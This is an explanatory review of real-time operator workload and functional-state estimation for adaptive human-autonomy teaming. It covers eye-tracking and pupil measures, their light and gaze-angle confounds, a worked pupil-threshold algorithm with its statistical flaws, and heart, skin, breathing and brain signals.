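# Estimating Operator Workload and State in Real Time from Eye Activity and Physiology for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming

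## What is operator state, and why would an autonomous system need to estimate it?

Operator state estimation means judging, while a person works, how loaded they are and how well they can cope with what comes next. The estimate draws on eye trackers, heart sensors, scalp electrodes and records of what the person does. Engineers want it for machines that share work with people. When an aircraft, a car or a group of robots can vary how much it does by itself, the operator's state should help determine how much it does at a given moment.

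One operator might supervise four uncrewed aircraft from a ground station, an arrangement that Wilson and Russell, two US Air Force researchers, tested. Each aircraft flies its route without help and transmits a radar image when it nears a target area. The operator has to find and approve the targets before the aircraft passes them. Fault messages also arrive. Ten minutes can pass with no events, or three images can arrive within half a minute.

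### Demands, load and capacity

*Taskload* means the demands a task imposes, whoever performs it. Here those demands are the number of images, the clutter in them and the seconds left before an aircraft passes its target. *Mental workload* means the share of a particular person's limited mental resources that those demands take up. Three images in half a minute impose the same taskload on a trainee and a veteran, but the trainee may have no resources left for a fault message, while the veteran handles it easily. *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* uses nearly the same definition of workload. There is no settled definition, though, and the 2022 survey *Human Mental Workload* counts at least 68. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, for example, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues follow Hart and Wickens (1990),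 who define workload as the cost to the human of meeting the task's requirements, which can show up as discomfort, worse performance or bodily reactions.

*Operator functional state* is a broader idea than workload. *WAUC*, a database paper, quotes the psychologist Robert Hockey's description of it as "the variable capacity of the operator for effective task performance". Sleep loss, illness, anxiety, heat and noise all affect it. At four in the morning, the aircraft operator may have both a low workload and a low capacity. For that reason, *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data*, a 2022 study of people piloting drone swarms, counts both overload and underload as non-functional. In overload, the task needs more than the person has, and in underload, the person disengages.

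*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening in the task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, the operator notices the fuel warning on the third aircraft, understands that it points to a leak, and predicts that the aircraft will not reach its second target. An operator can have a low workload and still not know where the third aircraft is.

The operator and the four aircraft form a *human-autonomy team*, a group of people and at least one autonomous system that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises a review by Sycara and Lewis, according to which team members have to predict one another, share an understanding of the task and adapt to one another. Good displays alone don't make this possible, because they show the operator each aircraft's position, fuel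 and route but give the aircraft no comparable information about the operator.

Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues (2020), in the US Army report *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions*, take their definition of state from control engineering, where it means the set of variables sufficient to work out how a system will respond to its next input. For a robot, these may be position, orientation and velocity. Engineers infer hidden state variables from outputs such as a gyroscope signal. The report likewise treats fatigue, stress, workload and trust as hidden variables between what happens to a person and how the person's body and behavior change in response. The analogy is limited because no one can check an estimate of workload directly, as engineers can check a robot's estimated position with a tape measure.

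### Why performance is a late signal

People tend to hold their results steady as work gets harder, so scoring an operator's results and stepping in when they fall is simpler than estimating the operator's state, but it can miss rising strain. Suppose images begin to arrive twice as fast. The operator notices the growing backlog and keeps up by trying harder or by letting the fault messages wait. Hockey described this in 1997 as *compensatory control*: the person either protects the main goal through extra effort, which brings fatigue, or lowers the goal. The score hardly changes until the operator can no longer compensate. The drone-swarm study describes a transitional state of this kind, in which the operator keeps performance up through very high mental effort, close to the limit of capacity.

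Some direct evidence suggests that an operator's physiology can change before performance does. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026), a review from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, reports that Hamann and Carstengerdes (2023) recorded brain activity in simulated flights and saw signs of growing fatigue while performance stayed fairly stable. This does not establish that physiological changes predict mistakes. *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, a 2024 study of supervisory control, notes that most earlier work had shown only that the signals respond to the task and can distinguish operator states, and had not yet explored whether they predict performance.

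Supervision makes the problem worse because the operator does so little that can be scored. In ten quiet minutes, the operator of the four aircraft may press two keys, whether they are studying a map carefully or daydreaming. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) made this a main argument for physiological measures in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy. They argued that a supervisor can think hard while making almost no overt response, so behaviour gives a poor sample of the mental work.

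The cause of a poor result is also unclear from the result alone. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person and a swarm of ground robots searching for earthquake victims. If the team collects few victims, the fault may lie with the robots, the person or their interaction, and each calls for a different remedy.

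### What fixed automation costs

Permanently automating the radar images would also spare the operator the workload peaks, but it leads to what human-factors researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*: a person who only watches a machine work loses track of the situation, and is then slower or less accurate when the machine fails and they have to take over. Endsley and Kiris demonstrated this in 1995. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, the starting point for *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), found that as automation takes on more of a task, workload falls and routine performance improves, but situation awareness and return-to-manual performance get worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

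The early experiments were less consistent. Wickens and Kessel (1981) had people detect a sudden change in a tracking system, and those who only monitored were slower than those who also steered. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987) ran a similar test using a task of assigning customers to queues and got the opposite result, though each person's "automated" run replayed their own earlier choices, which may have made the errors easier to spot. Kibbe and Wilson (1989) found no effect on what people remembered from a display. Parasuraman and colleagues, who review all three, suspected the deficit might be limited to continuous tracking. The later meta-analysis makes a broader effect more credible.

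Automation does not reliably free attention either. McDaniel (1988), writing about fighter aircraft, estimated that a pilot who continuously watches an automated function can intervene in about one second, while a pilot who is busy elsewhere needs several seconds. If the aircraft cannot survive a delay that long, the pilot has to keep watching.

The idea of giving operators help only when they need it is older than most of this evidence. William Rouse, an American systems engineer, proposed it in 1976, and in 1977 he sketched a scheme for allocating tasks according to the operator's momentary workload. Chu and Rouse (1979) then examined how decision responsibility might shift between human and computer when several tasks compete, and in 1988 Rouse set out the approach in its lasting form under the name *adaptive aiding*. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA also funded work on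 a "biocybernetic" channel between pilot and aircraft, an early version of the same idea that used bodily signals as the input. Rouse recalled that pilots' comments on the idea in 1974 and 1975 "ranged from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", and that by 1987 they had become positive but conservative.

The reasoning behind adaptive automation was that people should do the work by hand when the load is moderate, so that they stay practised and aware, and hand over part of it when the load peaks. It also answered the complaint that automation suited to the average pilot wastes the skill of the best one. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues still called it a promise with little experimental evidence behind it.

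### Adaptive or adaptable

In an *adaptable* system, the operator starts the change, as when the person with four aircraft presses a button to hand the fault messages to the system. In an *adaptive* system, the system starts it. Usage varies a little, since Scerbo's taxonomy, which Bailey and colleagues use, lets both the user and the system start changes in an adaptive system.

Adaptable designs are attractive mainly because they keep authority with the person. However, managing the aid is itself a task, and the operator has to do it just when they have no attention to spare. Hussein and colleagues call this time-consuming and potentially unsafe. Operators also tend strongly to keep manual control even when they could hand a task over. Bailey and colleagues compared adaptive and adaptable automation on a set of flight-like tasks. In one experiment, electrical signals from the scalp switched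 a tracking task between manual and automatic; in the other, participants pressed a button for ten seconds of automation. The only significant difference between the two groups was that people with the button reported higher workload. People with the button also did worse at a resource-management task than partners who received the same switches without choosing them. Having to choose therefore hurt performance on that task, but the adaptive system did not produce better performance than the adaptable one.

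Consent falls between these options. The system proposes a change and waits for approval. Designers of the Pilot's Associate, a US programme for an intelligent cockpit aid, favoured consent because it keeps the pilot aware of what the machine is doing. The drawback is that a busy pilot has another request to answer.

### Five kinds of trigger

A *trigger* is the condition that makes a system start or stop an adaptation. Parasuraman and colleagues sorted triggers into five types in 1992, and *Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) lists the same five.

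An autonomous system can use critical events to decide when to take over a task. For example, it could take over the fault messages whenever two aircraft approach targets within a minute of each other. The US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system used a small set of such rules, which the commander chose beforehand. In one mode, the system prepared a missile when an enemy aircraft reached a specified range, but left the operator to fire it. These rules need no sensors on the operator, and a planner can predict what they will do. But they assume that the event overloads whoever is on duty. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (2022) points out that a system that relies only on such external conditions behaves identically for every operator.

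An autonomous system can adapt when the operator's performance drops, as shown by a run of missed targets or slow replies. Performance measures can be interpreted on their own, since a reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast in almost any task. But problems show up in them late, and operators who are supervising act too rarely to provide much data. Designers can add a small probe task to get more responses, but this gives more work to the person they want to relieve.

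Physiological signals from the eyes, heart or brain arrive continuously and need no response from the operator, but they are ambiguous. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that a brain response of 15 microvolts cannot be interpreted without knowing the recording conditions, and Vogl stresses that the same bodily change can accompany workload, stress, fatigue or surprise. In a comparison by Lagu, Landry and Yoo (2013), heart-rate triggers moved tasks between human and machine more often than performance triggers did, but the benefits differed from task to task, so more frequent triggering is not necessarily better.

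A model of the operator predicts workload from the tasks in hand. Wickens's multiple-resource theory, for instance, holds that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same mental resource, so a second radar image should interfere more with watching the first than a spoken message would. Designers can build a model in advance and use it to predict the next peak in workload. However, the model's accuracy depends on its theory, and a complex job may need many models. Some of them will fail when an enemy deliberately acts unpredictably.

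A hybrid system might act only when two images are waiting and the operator's pupils have widened, so that each kind of evidence can compensate for gaps in the other. But Vogl warns that if head movement corrupts two signals at once, they will change together and look like independent confirmation.

### The loop: sense, estimate, decide, act

Whatever the trigger, a system that uses the operator's state follows the same four steps. It *senses* by recording pupil size and gaze with an eye tracker, heartbeats with a chest strap, and the list of waiting images with the console. It *estimates* the operator's state from the latest data, for example "workload probably high for this person". It *decides* whether that warrants a change, and which one. It *acts*, for example by taking over the fault messages, and then senses again.

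Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built a closed-loop system for twelve student air traffic controllers. Nine electrodes recorded each student's brain activity, and software converted it into a workload index. When the index rose above a threshold from that student's calibration run, the radar screen hid all but the critical alarms and removed aircraft that had no bearing on the student's sector.

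Vogl divides the chain more finely, into six layers, and argues that each step is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. For example, the operator's pupils may have widened because the screen went dark. If workload is high, it may be the productive kind that anyone would show with three images waiting. And if trouble is coming, removing the fault messages may still do harm, because the operator will know less about the third aircraft.

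An estimate of operator state does not by itself determine how a system should respond. In a driving simulator study by Cabrall and colleagues, two conditions triggered an adaptation when the driver looked away from the monitor for 1.5 seconds. In one, the automation took over the steering to cover for the driver, while in the other it gave the steering back to force the driver's attention onto the road.

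The last step also affects the first, which makes this a *closed loop*. Once the system has taken over the fault messages, the operator's heart rate may settle simply because the messages are gone, so a calmer signal is weak evidence that the operator could handle them again.

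## What do the eyes reveal about workload?

An eye tracker can do part of the sensing in this loop without touching the operator. It records where the operator looks, how wide the pupils are and when the eyelids close, all of which change with workload. These measures also vary with screen brightness, display layout, sleepiness and age, so a designer has to rule these out before attributing a change to workload.

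### How a camera measures gaze and pupil size

A video eye tracker shines invisible infrared light on the eye and films it, and software finds the pupil in each image. Before the task, the operator looks at a few known points on the screen, often five or nine, so that the software can match each eye position to a place on the display. The camera may be near the screen, in a pair of glasses or in a headset. Laboratory models commonly take 300 to 2,000 readings a second.

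The stream of gaze points consists of *fixations*, when the eye rests on one spot and takes in detail, and *saccades*, the jumps between them. A saccade lasts about 10 to 100 milliseconds, and according to *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*, people take in almost no visual information during it. A blink appears as a gap in the data because the lid hides the pupil.

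Pupil size is harder to measure, because the camera captures only a flat image of a round opening. *Gaze-angle dependency of pupil-size measurements in head-mounted eye tracking* (Petersch and Dierkes, 2021) lists three effects that distort the measurement: a more distant pupil looks smaller, a tilted pupil looks like an ellipse, and the cornea bends the light leaving the eye. The simplest software counts the pixels in the pupil's image, and that count shrinks whenever the eye turns away from the camera. Measuring the ellipse's longest axis reduces the error. Better software fits a three-dimensional model of the eyeball and calculates the pupil's width in millimetres.

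Even a three-dimensional eye model can misestimate pupil size if it leaves out the cornea. In earlier simulations by Dierkes and colleagues, the estimate was off by almost 10% when the eye had turned about 60 degrees from the camera. For a 4 mm pupil, that is about 0.4 mm, roughly as much as the pupil dilates during hard thinking. Petersch and Dierkes, who work for the company that sells the headset they tested, found that adding the cornea to the model removed the error on average across people, though individuals still differed.

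### Blinks, fixations and saccades

Tao, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload*, collected 91 studies and counted how often each measure changed significantly with workload. Pupil diameter changed significantly in 79% of cases, fixation duration in 73%, blink rate in 71% and blink duration in 58%. The median study had 16 participants. A significant result means only that the group average changed. The change may be too small to detect in one person during a thirty-second burst of radar images, and studies can find significant changes in opposite directions, as they often do for eye movements.

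| Measure | More to watch | More to remember or work out | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | Wider, unless the display is brighter | Wider, until the person reaches a limit | Narrower and less steady |
| Blink rate | Lower | Often higher | Higher |
| Blink duration | Often shorter | Little separate evidence | Longer closures |
| Fixation duration | Shorter in flight and driving, longer in surgery | Longer when information is hard to understand | Fewer fixations of 150 to 900 ms |
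| Saccade speed | Studies disagree | Lower peak speed in one multitasking study | Changes, and saccades become rarer |
| Gaze entropy | Higher in surgery | Little separate evidence | Little evidence |

People blink less when they have to keep watching. Tao and colleagues report lower blink rates in air traffic control, in emergency procedures at nuclear plants and in simulated flights where pilots had to recognise an abnormal aircraft angle. According to *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load*, blinking depends on dopamine activity and increases with time on task, fatigue and workload, but intensive visual work suppresses it. The operator of four aircraft might therefore blink less while checking radar images and more while working out a fuel problem in their head, even if the workload is equally heavy. Blinks also provide few data points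 over short periods, since someone who blinks 15 times a minute blinks only two or three times in ten seconds.

Eyelids are more useful for detecting sleepiness. PERCLOS is the share of time the eyes are more than 80% closed, although some researchers use 70%. Neubauer and colleagues note that it rises with fatigue.

Workload can make fixations longer or shorter. In the simulated flights and drives that Tao and colleagues reviewed, fixations became shorter as demands rose. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) covers 35 studies in real or near-real workplaces, where the results differ. Under load, surgeons made fewer and longer fixations, while forklift drivers made longer fixations and more of them. Fixations can become both longer and more numerous only if the work takes longer or the eyes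 spend less time moving.

One plausible explanation is that "load" covers two situations. The eyes have to move on sooner when there are more places to check, but they stay longer on an item that is difficult. Neubauer and colleagues do link long fixations to trouble understanding what is on view. They also link the onset of fatigue to fewer fixations lasting 150 to 900 milliseconds, the range associated with active thinking, but add that some researchers connect fixation duration more closely to workload than to fatigue.

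Saccades are no easier to interpret. Their peak speed fell with mental load in a simulated air traffic control study that Tao and colleagues cite, while *Monitoring Construction Workers’ Mental Workload Due to Heat Exposure* treats a higher average speed as a sign of difficulty. Part of the conflict may arise because longer saccades are faster, so a task that spreads its targets across a wide scene raises the average speed regardless of mental load. Findings on saccade length also conflict. It decreased in demanding air traffic control work, but the review of aviation, maritime and construction studies reports an increase with workload.

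*Gaze entropy* measures how widely and evenly a person spreads their gaze. If pᵢ is the share of time spent on display i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Equal time on each of four aircraft displays gives 2 bits, while 85% on one display and 5% on each of the others gives about 0.85. Diarra and colleagues include one study in which surgeons' entropy rose with workload and another in which higher entropy went with worse performance, while pupil diameter had no significant effect. An overloaded operator could instead fixate on a single display, which would lower the entropy. Gaze entropy may be a better measure of situation awareness than of workload, since it depends on which displays a person checks.

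Because of these conflicts, a designer cannot assume that a rule from the cockpit, such as "shorter fixations mean overload", also holds in an operating theatre. Each task needs its own trial to establish even whether a measure rises or falls with workload.

### Why the pupil widens with effort

Pupil size has tracked workload more consistently. Hess and Polt reported in 1964 that the pupil widens while people solve problems, and Kahneman and Beatty reported in 1966 that it widens as people hold more in memory. A ring of muscle narrows the pupil and radial muscle fibres widen it. Mental effort seems to widen it mainly by weakening the nerve signals that tighten the ring, according to work cited in *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance* (Pan, Klímová and colleagues, 2022). The locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that helps regulate alertness, probably plays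 a part, though its exact role is unsettled.

The pupil widens fairly quickly after a specific event. After a burst of noise, for example, it is widest about one second later. A difficult calculation has no clear starting moment and produces a slower, more spread-out widening (Mathôt and Vilotijević, 2022, *Methods in cognitive pupillometry*).

Pupil size does not always track workload. Pressing a key widens the pupil slightly, and so do loud sounds and emotion. *Sensory manipulation as a countermeasure to robot teleoperation delays* notes that complex movements enlarge the pupil and precise ones shrink it. People may also stop trying when a task exceeds what they can manage, and their pupils then narrow even though the task is no easier.

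Fatigue makes the pupil smaller and less steady. The *pupillary unrest index*, which adds up the absolute changes in diameter over time, increases with sleepiness. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, most people's pupils shrank over four ten-minute blocks, even without obvious fatigue. A personal baseline from the start of a shift can therefore be out of date an hour later.

### Light, gaze angle and age

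*Snip & Stitch* (Stribos, Koevoet and colleagues, 2026) reports that light changes pupil diameter by up to about 4 mm, while mental effort changes it by up to about 0.5 mm. When a scene brightens, the pupil starts to narrow after about 200 milliseconds and reaches its narrowest at about 750 milliseconds. When a scene darkens, the pupil can take 10 to 30 seconds to open fully. If an operator looks from a bright message window to a dark radar image, their pupils may therefore keep widening for half a minute with no change in workload.

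Pupil size depends on more than the brightness of the display. Mathôt and Vilotijević report that any visual change or movement narrows the pupil, that blue light narrows it for longer than red, and that it narrows briefly after saccades and blinks. Even imagining a bright object affects pupil size.

Gaze direction can change the measured pupil size by up to 1 mm, because the camera films the pupil from the side. Stribos and colleagues measured smaller errors, though they tested only five people, three of whom were authors. With one tracker, the median error was 0.05 mm when people looked 10 degrees away from the centre. With another, it was 0.03 mm at 10 degrees and 0.08 mm at 20 degrees. These errors are small compared with the largest effects of effort on pupil size, but many of those effects are also small. The error is dangerous when gaze direction changes with workload. If radar images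 appear on a side screen, for example, the operator looks away from the camera in every busy period, and the pupils seem to narrow just when effort should widen them.

Several methods correct pupil-size measurements for gaze angle. In *Multimodal decoding of error processing in a virtual reality flight simulation*, researchers had each participant follow a moving target, fitted a cubic curve to the resulting change in apparent pupil size, and subtracted it from the flight data. Another option, described in *From pre-processing to advanced dynamic modeling of pupil data*, is to include gaze position as a variable in the statistical model. Stribos and colleagues' method needs no calibration and assumes that the pupil's actual size barely changes during a saccade. The software cuts out the saccade, compares the median of the four readings before it with the median of the four after it, and shifts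 the later data to match. This removed about 71 to 81% of the error after one saccade, but an operator makes thousands of saccades in an hour, and the leftover errors could add up.

Pupil size also decreases steadily with age at every light level, as *Pupillary Responses for Cognitive Load Measurement to Classify Difficulty Levels* notes. A 60-year-old working hard may have narrower pupils than a 25-year-old at rest, so raw diameters are not comparable across a crew. Researchers usually record a personal baseline while the person looks at a plain screen for 400 milliseconds to 10 seconds. This corrects for age and natural differences in pupil size, but not for a scene whose brightness keeps changing.

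### Remedies for the light problem

Laboratory researchers deal with light by keeping it constant. Mathôt and Vilotijević recommend showing the same images in every condition, so that only the person's mental state differs. They also recommend keeping the gaze fixed on one point and leaving two to three seconds of calm after each event. Operators cannot meet these conditions while working, but designers can match the brightness of the displays and keep the room evenly lit.

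Measuring workload from the pupil requires light that is at the right level as well as constant. Pan and colleagues asked 24 people to judge spoken sums while a screen stepped through ten brightness levels for a minute each, and analysed the data from 19 of them. The easy sums added one to a number, and the hard ones were subtractions such as 42 minus 18. Hard sums widened the pupil by about 0.2 mm at the dark end and by very little at the bright end. They suggest middle levels, roughly 5 to 37 candela per square metre, because everyone showed some effect there. *Luminance effects on pupil dilation in speech-in-noise recognition* also reports that room brightness changed the size of the pupil's response to effortful listening.

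The alternative is to let the light vary and remove its effect afterwards. Software can learn how one person's pupil responds to brightness, predict its size from the current scene, and treat the difference between the measured and predicted sizes as mental effort. This suits operators better, but simple subtraction assumes that effort widens the pupil by the same amount in any light, a pattern that best described only two of the 19 people in Pan and colleagues' study. With subtraction alone, the same effort gives a smaller difference on a bright screen than on a dark one, so a limit that works in dim conditions will miss overload in bright ones.

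Predicting the pupil's response to light is also difficult outside a laboratory. Neubauer and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no widely accepted model could do this for complex scenes such as films or real surroundings. Researchers have tried more flexible models, including the neural network in *A Recurrent Neural Network for Attenuating Non-cognitive Components of Pupil Dynamics*. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* calls the view that pupil measurement belongs only in the laboratory outdated because the equipment has shrunk, but smaller trackers have not solved the prediction problem and still have to cope with sunlight.

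Another group of methods measures the pupil's rapid fluctuations rather than its overall size. The *Index of Cognitive Activity* (ICA) is based on the idea that thinking causes small, quick dilations while light causes larger, slower changes. Software uses wavelet analysis to split the signal into slow and fast components, removes the slow ones and the noise, and counts the quick dilations that remain. Its inventor, Sandra Marshall, patented the method, and *Optimizing the usage of pupillary based indicators for cognitive workload* criticises it because the algorithm is unpublished, so outsiders cannot verify it. The *Index of Pupillary Activity* (IPA) imitates the ICA with fully documented steps. Its successor, the low/high version or LHIPA, is the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations. As load increases, the IPA should rise and the LHIPA should fall.

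The two open versions, the IPA and the LHIPA, do not always agree. In a three-dimensional viewing task, *Task-Evoked Pupillary Dynamics Are Altered in Post-COVID Syndrome* reports lower LHIPA values in patients than in healthy people, as expected if the patients found the task more demanding, while the IPA failed in that setting. *Social wayfinding in virtual reality* relies on the assumption that light does not affect the LHIPA.

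The main weakness is the claim that light affects the pupil slowly. This is true when a scene darkens, but when a scene brightens, the pupil narrows faster than it responds to anything else, according to Mathôt and Vilotijević. An index that counts only dilations avoids much of this problem. Researchers also disagree about which pupil changes count as fast. One group puts the slow band below 1.6 cycles per second and the fast band between 1.6 and 4. Another, working with 21 programmers, chose 0.06 to 0.29 for the slow band and 0.29 to 0.49 for the fast one, so its entire fast band falls inside the first group's slow band.

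The ICA, IPA and LHIPA all need a finished recording, so they can't be used in a system that has to respond during the task. *Measuring Mental Effort in Real Time Using Pupillometry* (Jayawardena, Jayawardana and Gwizdka, 2025) presents an online version, RIPA2. The filters in its predecessor, RIPA, let through changes of up to 82.5 and 340.5 cycles per second at the sampling rate of its first test, far above the 4 cycles per second at which thought affects the pupil. RIPA2 lowers these limits to about 0.29 and 4 cycles per second. One filter estimates how quickly the pupil is changing over a long stretch of data, and the other does so over a short stretch. The software squares both speeds and subtracts the long-stretch result from the short-stretch result. The long filter needs 973 readings, or 3.2 seconds of data, so each estimate describes the pupil as it was about 1.6 seconds earlier.

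Jayawardena and colleagues tested RIPA2 on students with an *n-back* task, in which people watch a series of letters and press a key when the current letter matches the one shown n steps before. The index averaged 0.159 for the easiest version, 0.206 for two steps back and 0.178 for three. They suggest that people disengaged at three steps, but the drop from two steps to three was not significant, and they had kept only sessions with more than 80% correct answers, which makes disengagement less likely. The averages for the easiest and two-step versions differ by about half a standard deviation, so many readings from the easiest version were higher than readings from the two-step version. RIPA2 was also higher when people chose between hotels or other options online than when they checked facts. Neither test deliberately varied the lighting. Because RIPA2 squares the speed of change in pupil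 size, a pupil that narrows quickly at a bright window can raise the index just as dilation does.

### A pupil algorithm, step by step

Aygun, Fu and colleagues used light subtraction in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates* to determine when simulated robots should change their behaviour. Every 30 seconds, their algorithm estimates whether the person's workload has been high.

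It starts with the person's response to light. Inside a virtual-reality headset, the screen stays black for 10 seconds and then brightens to white in 18 steps of grey, with two seconds for each. Software fits a cubic curve to the pupil sizes. Suppose that for one operator, with brightness L running from 0 for black to 1 for white, the curve is

f(L) = 7 − 6L + 4L² − 2L³ millimetres.

It predicts a pupil of 7 mm on black, 4.75 mm on middle grey and 3 mm on white.

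The next step is to set a personal limit, τ, for the operator. The operator does the task alone for five minutes while events arrive faster and faster. The software deletes readings below 0.8 mm, which are probably blinks, and above 10 mm, which are impossible, and fills each gap with a straight line between its neighbours. It subtracts the pupil size that the light curve predicts, smooths the result with a moving average, squares it, and smooths it again. τ is the mean of these final values plus two standard deviations. For example, a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.03 give τ = 0.04 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.10.

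During the real task, the software repeats the same steps on the latest 30 seconds of data and compares the highest final value with τ. In the invented example below, the screen stays at middle grey, so the predicted pupil size is always 4.75 mm. The example uses one reading every five seconds, although a real tracker would supply many per second, and each moving average covers two values.

| Second | Reading (mm) | After cleaning | Minus 4.75 | Smoothed | Squared | Smoothed again |
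|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.85 | 4.85 | 0.10 | | | |
| 5 | 4.85 | 4.85 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.010 | |
| 10 | 0.40 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| 15 | 5.15 | 5.15 | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.068 |
| 20 | 5.15 | 5.15 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.133 |
| 25 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.100 |

The reading of 0.40 mm comes from a blink, so the software replaces it with 5.00 mm, halfway between its neighbours. The highest value in the last column is 0.133, which exceeds 0.10, so the algorithm returns "high workload".

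The steps do not correct for gaze angle. Their lower cut-off is also more lenient than that of Pan and colleagues, who discarded anything under 2 mm. If a half-closed eyelid produced a reading of 1.5 mm, these steps would keep it, leaving a large false difference.

### What squaring and the maximum do to the result

Aygun and colleagues square the difference between measured and predicted pupil diameter to make large changes stand out. A difference of 0.2 mm becomes 0.04 and a difference of 0.4 mm becomes 0.16, so twice the dilation counts four times as much. But squaring also removes the minus sign, so a pupil 0.4 mm narrower than the light curve predicts gives 0.16 too, and the algorithm reports high workload. Late in a quiet night shift, the system could mistake a drowsy supervisor with shrinking pupils for an overloaded one, and might take away the little work that was keeping them awake.

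A change in light causes the same error. Suppose the screen switches from white to middle grey. The predicted pupil size jumps from 3 mm to 4.75 mm at once, but the pupil takes many seconds to open. If it has reached only 3.75 mm after five seconds, the difference is −1 mm and its square is 1, ten times the limit in the example. Smoothing would not remove an error that lasts this long. The problem does not show up during calibration because the calibration screen only gets brighter, and pupils adapt quickly to brighter light.

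Setting negative differences to zero before squaring would remove most of these false alarms, but only if the light curve is accurate. If pupils shrink during a long session, a pupil that dilates may still be smaller than the old curve predicts. Aygun and colleagues repeated the light calibration before each ten-minute trial, which limits this problem but would be awkward during a real shift.

Because the algorithm uses the maximum, a single peak determines the result for the whole window. In the table, only one of the four final values exceeds the limit, and their average, 0.080, is below it. Using the maximum fits poorly with the reasoning behind the method. Aygun and colleagues describe brief peaks as moments of urgency that add up to high workload when they come often, and they chose 30 seconds because a short window would catch only isolated moments. But the algorithm doesn't count peaks,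 so a longer window only gives a single peak more chances to occur.

A window can contain a value above the limit by chance, even if the person's workload is no higher than its average in the solo run. If the final values followed a normal curve, about 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. Squaring skews the values and can push the share towards 5%. Neighbouring readings tend to be similar, so a window holds far fewer independent values than readings. Using the 2.3% figure, the chance that at least one of ten independent values exceeds the limit is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. With 30 independent values, it is about 50%.

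In the team experiment, a high workload reading from either of two people could set off the robots' helpful behaviour, and the robots spent 80% of their time in that mode. If the two crossed their limits independently, each would have done so in roughly 55% of windows. Some of that high workload was surely real, since events came faster and faster by design. But Aygun and colleagues also excluded three pairs because their readings never set off the adaptation. A limit that some people cross most of the time and others never cross may not indicate the same workload for each person.

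Requiring a lasting change avoids the single-peak problem. *Not All Scaffolds Are Equal* (2026), a study of people debugging computer programs, inferred disengagement only when the IPA stayed more than two standard deviations below a person's resting baseline for over 60 seconds. Such a rule delays detection, and a 60-second rule for overload would miss a burst of three radar images in half a minute. A designer could instead require that a certain share of the values in the 30-second window exceed the limit. In the worked example, one value in four exceeds it, so a rule requiring half would have classified workload as normal.

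## What do heart, skin, breathing and brain signals add?

An operator's pupils widen during hard work, but also when the screen gets darker. A second kind of sensor could help tell these causes apart, because a dimmer display has little direct effect on heartbeat or sweat. The other signals also have problems. The table compares five of these signals, and its delay entries apply to a system that has to respond during the task.

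| Signal | What the sensor records | Usual features | Delay before a change shows | Main artefacts | Burden on the wearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | The heart's voltage | Heart rate, variation between beats | Seconds for heart rate, minutes for slow variation | Missed beats, posture, movement, breathing | Usually three sticky electrodes on the chest |
| Skin conductance | How well sweaty skin conducts electricity | Overall level, number and size of brief rises | 1 to 3 seconds to start, then 1 to 3 to peak | Heat, movement, any startling event | Electrodes, often on the fingers or palm |
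| Respiration | Expansion of the chest | Breathing rate, depth, regularity | Several breaths of about 4 seconds each | Speech, sighs, movement | An elastic band |
| Electroencephalogram (EEG) | Voltage on the scalp | Power in several frequency bands, ratios between them | Almost none in the brain, but 0.5 to 30 seconds of data per estimate | Blinks, face and neck muscles, loose electrodes, mains current | 15 to 30 minutes of fitting for a research cap |
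| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Infrared light that returns through the forehead | Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood: average, slope, peak | Several seconds | Blood flow in the scalp, movement | A headband |

### What each sensor measures

Each heartbeat produces a sharp spike in the ECG, and software measures the time between spikes. An interval of 900 milliseconds corresponds to about 67 beats a minute (60,000 ÷ 900). *Heart-rate variability* is how much these intervals vary. A common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between consecutive intervals. For example, intervals of 900, 940, 910 and 950 milliseconds differ by 40, −30 and 40, which gives an RMSSD of 37 milliseconds. Neubauer and colleagues cite 42 milliseconds as a typical value, with a normal range from 19 to 75.

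Software can also split the variation in heart rate into a fast band, 0.15 to 0.4 cycles per second, and a slow one, 0.04 to 0.15. The fast band mostly reflects breathing, because the heart speeds up as a person inhales and slows as they exhale. *Fuzzy-Based Sensor Fusion for Cognitive Load Assessment in Inclusive Manufacturing Strategies* reports that mental effort reduces power in the fast band and increases it in the slow one. Measuring the slow band takes at least four minutes of data, so it can't show the effect of a half-minute burst of radar images. Slow breathing can also produce the pattern expected of mental effort in a calm operator, because at eight breaths a minute, or 0.13 cycles per second, the breathing effect moves from the fast band into the slow one.

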